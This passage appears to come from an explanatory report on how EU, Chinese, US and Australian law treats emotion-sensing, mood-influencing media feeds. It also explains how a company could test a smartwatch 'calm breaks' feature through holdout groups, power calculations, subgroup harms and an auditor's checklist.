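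The duty to give this notice has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) delayed some neighbouring rules.

| Rule | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026, not delayed |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated media | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
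| Requirements for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk requirements include risk management, human oversight and a statement of how accurate the system is. The accuracy statement could embarrass the maker of a stress detector, because watches produce so many false alarms in daily life. But a system on the market before December 2027 is generally exempt from these requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so companies have a reason to launch early.

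The smartwatch app, as first described, breaks the notice rule because it tells the man nothing. But the rule only requires the company to tell him that emotion recognition is operating, and doesn't clearly require it to say that it is filling his feed with comedy to calm him. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* stresses that giving notice isn't enough to make the system lawful. An employer therefore can't get around the workplace ban by posting a notice.

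An app could also avoid the notice rule by inferring mood from something other than biometric data. The guidelines treat typing rhythm as biometric, but not what someone writes. Skipped songs and watch time probably aren't biometric either, though one could argue otherwise because the Act refers to behavioural characteristics.

### When an inferred mood is health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still applies alongside the AI Act. The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal information about a person's physical or mental health. A company generally needs explicit consent to use such data for entertainment.

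Information about a person's mood is only sometimes health data. "He picked the party playlist" is ordinary personal data, while "he shows signs of depression" is health data, even if an app inferred it only from songs. European data protection regulators advised in 2015 that a conclusion about someone's health counts as health data whether or not it is accurate, so a company can't escape the rule by admitting that its detector is poor.

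Stress readings fall between these cases. A single guess that someone is tense this evening may reveal little about their health, but months of heart rates and stress scores could suggest an anxiety disorder or a heart problem. A company would be unwise to treat those records as ordinary data.

The EU's Court of Justice has read the protected categories broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, because readers could deduce it. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even though customers might be buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, an inference from a pulse can be health data even if the pulse itself seems harmless.

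If the readings are health data, the four forms of consent compared in the previous section have different legal value:

- Accepting general terms of service isn't explicit consent, because the user hasn't specifically agreed to this use of his health data.
- Opting in to a named feature can be valid if the company explains what it does and lets the user refuse without losing the rest of the app.
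- A standing instruction can be valid only while he can cancel it as easily as he gave it. An app that kept playing comedy over his protests, because he had told it to while calm, would probably fail this test.
- Asking in the moment is not enough on its own, because the app has to interpret his pulse before it knows when to ask.

In the "calm breaks" design, consent comes at the right time, because the user turns the feature on before the app starts looking for signs of tension. A parent has to consent for children below an age that each EU country sets between 13 and 16. Workers' consent to their employer is rarely valid, because they may fear the consequences of refusing.

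### What platforms must explain and offer

The Digital Services Act (DSA) adds rules for online platforms, which host material that users upload and share with the public. A short-video app is a platform in this sense, but a service that streams only licensed films is not. Small companies are exempt from most of these rules.

Platforms may not design their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely. Examples include repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. A calming app that asked every night for permission to read data from the user's watch could break this rule. But the rule doesn't cover practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already regulates, and it isn't clear that swapping one clip for another counts as designing an interface.

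A platform must also explain in its terms the main criteria its recommender system uses and why some matter more than others. If a user's pulse strongly affects what they see, the platform must say so there. Few people read the terms, so this rule probably helps journalists and regulators more than users.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one profiling-free version of each recommender system. Picking clips because a user's watch suggests they are stressed is clearly profiling, so they must be able to avoid it. This protects their choice but may not improve their mood, since X users who switched to a chronological feed felt no measurable benefit.

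These platforms must also assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including risks to mental well-being. The Commission has relied on these duties in its case against TikTok.

### The TikTok proceedings

The Commission has issued several sets of preliminary findings against TikTok but hasn't made a final decision on the design of its feed. A preliminary finding is like a charge, and TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply before the Commission decides.

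On 6 February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In its preliminary view, TikTok hadn't properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. The Commission also thought users could dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools too easily. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

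TikTok called this description of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July. On 6 November, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, and the Commission thinks these "rabbit holes" can damage mental health.

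The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission believes TikTok's attempts to vary the feed don't do enough to stop people seeing similar videos repeatedly. The Commission also believes that pressing "not interested" may achieve little, because the software gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they ask for. It wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal. In the toy model of a feed that agitates its users, removing watch time from the reward would also remove the incentive to agitate them.

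TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users had direct control over what they saw, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. If the Commission confirms its views, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Only the advertising transparency part of this investigation had ended by then. According to the Czech news report *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* from ČT24, that part closed in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok.

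Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the November findings rest on the duties to assess risks diligently and to take reasonable and effective measures against them. A platform can fail the first duty without anyone measuring an average harm. The trials in which leaving social media barely improved people's average emotional state are therefore relevant to the size of the risk, but they aren't a complete defense of TikTok.

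The same duties would apply to a very large platform that wanted to calm its users. Even with good intentions, it should find out beforehand whether a soothing feed keeps people up at night or hides information they need.

### China, the United States and Australia

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, so they would apply to an AI companion but not to a feed of animal clips. A draft from December 2025 would have barred providers from aiming to control users' psychology or make them dependent, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. Companion apps that plead with users to stay would have had difficulty complying with that last provision.

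The Chinese draft would also have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to step in when someone showed extreme emotion or signs of addiction. European law, by contrast, restricts some uses of emotion inference. The Chinese requirement could help a user in crisis, but it would also give companies a reason to monitor everyone's feelings. The final rules may differ from the draft, so providers need to check them.

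The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's ban, but some states regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs that a user may be suicidal and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a plan for suicidal users and to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if users could reasonably mistake it for a person. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

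The laws' requirements on suicide could save lives. The reminders may help less, since in the experiments on sycophantic chatbots, telling people that advice came from an AI didn't weaken the effect of flattery. Neither law would cover the smartwatch app unless it added an AI companion.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that features such as endless feeds can make a company liable.

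TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta agreed in August to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by a majority of US states. The states had accused it of deliberately hooking children and concealing its research on the harm. The settlement isn't a ruling that the accusations were true, but its size gives other companies a strong reason to look at their designs.

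Australia has proposed legislation that would let users opt out of recommendation algorithms, the Harvard Gazette reports. Every feed needs some algorithm to order it, even if only "newest first", so a useful law would have to specify which data the alternative feed may use. If it ruled out only clicks and watch time, an app could still use the man's pulse.

### What remains lawful

In the EU, mild, undisclosed calming may fall outside the AI Act's ban on manipulation if it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Suppose a film service moves gentle comedies to the top of everyone's home page after 10 p.m. without saying why. It doesn't measure viewers' pulses or profile them, and it probably harms no one. The service also isn't a platform under the DSA, so that law doesn't require it to explain its ranking.

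The law restricts the smartwatch app much more, even if the app is just as harmless. The app has to disclose that it uses emotion recognition, and under the GDPR it has to tell the man what it uses his data for. "To personalise your experience" would be a poor description of an attempt to calm him down. If the readings are health data, the app also needs his explicit consent.

An app that inferred his mood from skipped clips would probably avoid both the emotion recognition notice and the need for explicit consent, as long as it drew no conclusions about his health. It would still have to state its purpose, but could do so in a privacy policy that he never opens. The law is therefore stricter about how an app detects his mood than about how it influences him, even though the two apps might send him the same clips.

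Sunstein tells the Harvard Gazette that people need a new "right not to be manipulated", with laws against the worst forms. Such a right might protect the man, depending on how lawmakers defined it. If they kept the AI Act's threshold of significant harm, the new right would add little for him. Without that threshold, they would have to decide whether the film service's late-night comedies were manipulation too.

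A company can stay well clear of the ban by explaining itself to users. DLA Piper reports that the guidelines separate manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as long as it explains the system's aims and how it works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that complying with the GDPR lowers the risk of breaking the ban. "Calm breaks" would need only a settings screen and a one-line question, which is much easier than arguing in court about how much harm the feature does.

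## Testing whether the system helps and does no harm

The "Calm breaks" feature could be lawful and openly offered but fail to calm anyone. It could also relax people for ten minutes and then keep them up until two in the morning. To find out, the company has to compare people who have the feature with similar people who don't. It should plan the comparison before launch, because afterwards it will have dozens of results to choose from, and some will look good by chance.

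### Choosing the outcome before launch

The company should first write down one main outcome, when to measure it, and how large a change would matter. For calm breaks, it could ask "How tense are you now, from 0 to 10?" fifteen minutes after the watch raises an alarm. It should time the question from the alarm rather than the end of the clips, because the clips probably suit the people who watch to the end.

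The watch's readings would be a poor main outcome. The alarm goes off when a reading is unusually high, so the next one will probably be lower whatever the app does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it would make the clips look effective even if they did nothing.

Questionnaires can mislead in a similar way. In *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Anvari and Lakens asked 775 Dutch students and British adults about their feelings twice, a few days apart. Some people said their negative emotions hadn't changed, yet their scores for those emotions had fallen by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. People tend to give higher scores the first time they answer, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. A company without a comparison group could mistake that drop for a benefit.

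The company should report watch time but not count it as success. *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's guidelines on feed design, treats judging feed teams only by engagement as a cause for alarm. A team whose bonus depends on minutes watched has a reason to want a calm break to turn into another hour of viewing.

### Keeping a holdout group

To measure a feature's effect, a company can randomly withhold it from some users, who are called a holdout group. For calm breaks, the company should draw this group from people who have asked for the feature and agreed to a test in which some of them have to wait. People who want help with stress are probably more stressed than other users, so comparing the two could make a useful feature look harmful.

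The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that platforms keep a holdout group of users on the same version of the service for at least 12 months, and start a new group each year. Everyone should still get fixes that prevent immediate harm. The test needs to be long because a change that reduces use in the first month may leave people more satisfied after a year. Large platforms can run tests of this length. Meta withheld advertisements from some users for years, and Twitter did the same with personalised feeds.

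The platform also has to maintain the holdout group's feed. If engineers stop retraining the software behind it, that feed gets worse and the new feature looks better by comparison. The institute therefore wants an independent auditor to inspect both versions.

The two groups can also affect each other through the recommender system. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) gives the example of a test in which one version of a feed puts more weight on viewing time and so recommends more long videos. Users' responses to those videos change the software's predictions, which both versions of the feed use.

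The company could train each version only on its own users' data, but *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out that each version would then have less to learn from, especially if one group is small. If the versions share data, a holdout group of 1% is strongly affected by the other 99% of users, who supply nearly all of the data.

### Testing one alarm at a time

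A holdout group helps the company measure a feature's effect over months. To learn whether a single break helps, the company could run a micro-randomised trial, which randomises the same person repeatedly, as *Optimizing an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Microintervention Via a Mobile App* explains. Each time the watch raised an alarm, the app would randomly offer a break or do nothing, and would ask about tension fifteen minutes later in both cases. The company could also see when breaks help, for example after work but not at midnight.

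Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025) noted in *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises* that there is little evidence so far on apps that intervene when someone seems stressed. *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses*, a trial that enrolled 213 people, should add to that evidence. Everyone gets standard advice on managing stress, and one group also gets short exercises on a phone when software estimates that they need them. The researchers planned to measure sleep and physical activity as well as stress, but their published protocol has no results.

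### How many people a trial needs

The smaller the effect, the more people a trial needs. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a two-sided test that gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. With two equal groups, the number needed is:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

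| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | Roughly the smallest change in mood that people notice |
| 0.2 | 392 | A small effect by convention |
| 0.06 | 4,360 | The benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | The effect of sleep reminders on total app use, described below |

A platform with millions of users doesn't need groups of equal size. If nearly everyone has the feature, a holdout group of about 19,600 users is enough to detect an effect of 0.02.

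These numbers hold only if everyone in the feature group uses the feature. Suppose calm breaks reduce tension by 0.4 standard deviations, but only one person in five accepts one. The average effect across the group is then 0.08 standard deviations, and the trial needs about 2,450 people per group instead of 98. The company can't solve this by counting only the people who accepted, because they may differ from those who didn't.

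A trial that is too small can also make a harmful feature look safe. The company should decide in advance how much harm it would tolerate, then show that the actual harm is smaller. To rule out an increase in tension of 0.1 standard deviations, it would need about 1,570 people per group, assuming the feature really has no effect.

### Effects that nobody notices

Anvari and Lakens also asked people whether their feelings had changed since the first questionnaire. The scores of those who felt "a little less negative" had dropped by an average of 0.21 points more than the scores of those who felt the same. For the other small changes, such as feeling a little more positive, the difference was between 0.26 and 0.39 points. These thresholds are rough, since people's answers about change matched their scores only moderately well.

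An effect of 0.02 standard deviations is about 0.014 points on that scale, a fifteenth of the smallest of these differences. A platform can still detect it because random differences between people largely cancel out in a big group. With 39,200 people in each group, chance typically moves the gap between the two averages by only about 0.007 standard deviations. A statistically significant benefit can therefore be too small for any user to notice, and a company that advertises one should say how large it is.

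### Harm to a few people

An improvement in average mood can also hide harm to some users. Suppose calm breaks improve the mood of 95% of users by 0.1 standard deviations and worsen the mood of the other 5% by 0.5. Average mood still improves by 0.07 standard deviations. A trial with 3,200 people per group would probably detect that benefit, and the company might launch the feature without learning about the harm.

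If the people harmed have something in common, such as using the app after midnight, the same trial is large enough to reveal it. Each group would contain about 160 of these people, and detecting an effect of 0.5 takes only 63. The company would have to look for such patterns, so it should name the subgroups in its plan, including children, the heaviest users and people whose watches raise the most alarms. Testing 20 subgroups with no real effects would produce about one false positive on average, so the company should repeat the trial before acting on a surprising result.

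The people harmed may have nothing in common that the company records. In that case, the company can compare the percentage of users in each group whose mood became much worse. One person's decline proves little, because moods change for many reasons, but it would be a warning if large declines were more common in the group with the feature.

### Following users after the break and after the feature ends

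Besides asking about tension after fifteen minutes, the company should ask again the next morning, when users can report whether they slept less because of the break. It should also follow up after some months, because early benefits can fade, as they did in the British chatbot trial.

*Protocol for randomized personalized trial for stress management* describes a useful schedule for a planned trial of 212 people. The trial starts with two weeks of measurement before any treatment. One group then has 12 weeks of stress-management sessions by video or audio, followed by two weeks of assessment and two more of observation. A Fitbit tracks sleep and steps throughout, and short questionnaires track stress.

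The company could also end the calm breaks feature early for a random half of the volunteers, after telling them at the start that this might happen. If those people became tenser than people who had never had the feature, they might have come to depend on it.

### Deciding when to stop

A company that checks its results every week and stops as soon as they look significant is more likely to find benefits that don't exist. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% threshold, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. The company can bring it back to 5% by fixing the number of checks in advance and using a stricter threshold of about 1.6% for each.

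Pausing a feature should require less evidence than declaring it a success, since users lose only some calming videos during a pause. The plan for calm breaks might require a pause if people with the feature sleep less or use the app more after 1 a.m. than the holdout group. Staff should also investigate any report that a break delayed someone's response to danger. The person who can order a pause should not have a bonus that depends on the launch.

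Rare harms need a separate rule because a trial may contain no cases. If none of n people is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. A trial of 98 people with no serious harm therefore can't rule out a rate of 3%. A trial of 39,200 people with the same result would rule out a rate above about 1 in 13,000.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

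*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to bed and ended up with more late-night viewing. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software raised the scores of the reminder clips so that one was more likely to appear. It stopped after each user's first reminder clip, so the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in an average user's daily feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

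Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The rise in total use was 0.0202 standard deviations, or a little over two minutes a day if these users matched the platform's average of 1.8 hours. But only 18.5% of the campaign group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the other group. Luo and colleagues estimate that among people who received a clip because of the campaign, late-night use rose by 93% and total use by 14%.

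Late-night use stayed higher after the campaign ended, by 6.9% in the following week and 3.6% in the eighth. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, although the increase was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in three of them.

#### How the recommender may have learned from the clips

The researchers think the campaign corrected a mistake in the recommender system. If the software underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows him celebrity videos, so it collects little evidence that it is wrong. The reminder clips supplied that evidence. Their model works roughly like this:

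new estimate = old estimate + weight of new evidence × (observed interest − old estimate)

The software changes the feed only if its estimate of a user's interest in celebrity videos moves by more than a set threshold. Suppose the estimate is 0.2, the true figure is 0.6, and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary viewing includes so few celebrity videos that the evidence has a weight of 0.1, so the estimate moves by 0.04 and the feed stays the same. Responses to the campaign raise the weight to 0.5, so the estimate moves by 0.2 and the software starts showing more celebrity videos. It continues to do so after the campaign because it keeps the new estimate.

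Several results fit this explanation. The recommended videos changed for weeks after the campaign, and categories that celebrity fans already tended to see gained the most. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no change in total use. The campaign also had no effect on live stream viewing, which the boosted feed ranking didn't control.

#### Other explanations

After seeing the clips, people became more willing to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, and closeness to celebrity content made no clear difference. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity videos, the increase should have been larger for videos close to that subject. If they had made people fonder of the platform as a whole, live-stream viewing should probably have risen too, though Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully exclude this second explanation.

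They also argue that the effects of persuasion or novelty would have worn off quickly, and that habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns instead of changing what the feed recommended. The argument about habit is less convincing. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games was 3.9% larger than in the comparison group, but the share going to celebrity entertainment was only 0.6% larger. If the software had mainly learned that people liked celebrities, one would expect celebrity videos to gain more. Perhaps some people got used to staying up late, when the feed contains more games.

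The researchers also expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates lean that way, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. Reminders may even have slightly reduced late-night use among people who hadn't been up late the week before, though the evidence is weak.

The researchers used the software's recommendations to infer what it had learned, without seeing its estimates of users' interests. The platform could test the explanation directly by excluding responses to the clips from the training data for a random half of the campaign group. If late-night use rose just as much in that half, the explanation would be wrong.

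Nobody measured sleep or well-being. Some users may have enjoyed a better feed, and others may have gone to work exhausted. The campaign failed to reduce late-night use, which was its aim, but a team that looked only at engagement would have called it a success. A calm break at 1 a.m. could have the same effect on the man with the smartwatch if his ordinary feed learns from it what keeps him watching at that hour.

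### What an outside auditor should ask

An auditor needs the company's raw records as well as its summary, because several common failures are visible only in the details.

| Question | Records to request | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company choose the outcome before launch? | Dated trial plan and every later version | The report leads with watch time or an outcome missing from the plan |
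| Were the groups comparable? | Assignment log, earlier behaviour, numbers who left | The groups differed before launch, or many more people are missing from one |
| Did engineers maintain the holdout group's feed? | Retraining dates for both versions | The holdout group's ratings fall while the feature group's stay level |
| Who answered the mood questions? | Questions sent and answered in each group | Fewer people answer in one group |
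| Does the ordinary feed learn from calming clips? | List of training data and scoring weights | Night use or recommendations change outside the breaks and stay changed |
| Did anyone get worse? | Results for planned subgroups, and the full spread of scores | The average improves, but more people have large falls |
| What happened when the feature ended? | Mood and use for some weeks afterwards | People become tenser than those who never had it |
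| Who could stop the trial? | Stopping rule, dates of checks, decisions | The trial ended at an unplanned check, just after a good result |

Suppose the company tests calm breaks on 6,000 people who asked for them. Fifteen minutes after an alarm, people with the feature rate their tension at 4.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.3 in the holdout group, and the company reports a success.

The auditor finds that 60% of the holdout group answered the question, but only 45% of people with the feature did. Some may have been too irritated by the otters to reply. If the missing 15% would have given an average rating of 6.5, the benefit disappears:

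(45 × 4.9 + 15 × 6.5) ÷ 60 = 5.3

The auditor doesn't know what the users who didn't answer would have said, but she can ask the company to contact a random sample of them. Unanswered questions are a familiar problem in trials that randomise each alarm, and *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) discusses it.

She then checks how much people used the app after 1 a.m. on days without a calm break. If the feature group used it more, the ordinary feed may have learned from their responses to the clips, and the company should repeat the test with those responses excluded from training. She also compares how many people in each group say a week later that they have dealt with what was bothering them. If fewer people in the feature group say so, the clips may be helping them forget problems they need to solve.

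Some harm may look like success in the data. A woman who lives with a violent partner might accept every break, report less tension afterwards and never complain. The auditor should ask people who work with abuse victims how the feature could go wrong, and check that users can report a problem privately. The company shouldn't try to identify abused users from their pulse and viewing history.

She should also reject any claim that calm breaks reduce violence. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users would assault someone during the trial without the feature, and the feature halved that rate. The company would need about 470,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need a reliable record of assaults, which a media app doesn't have.
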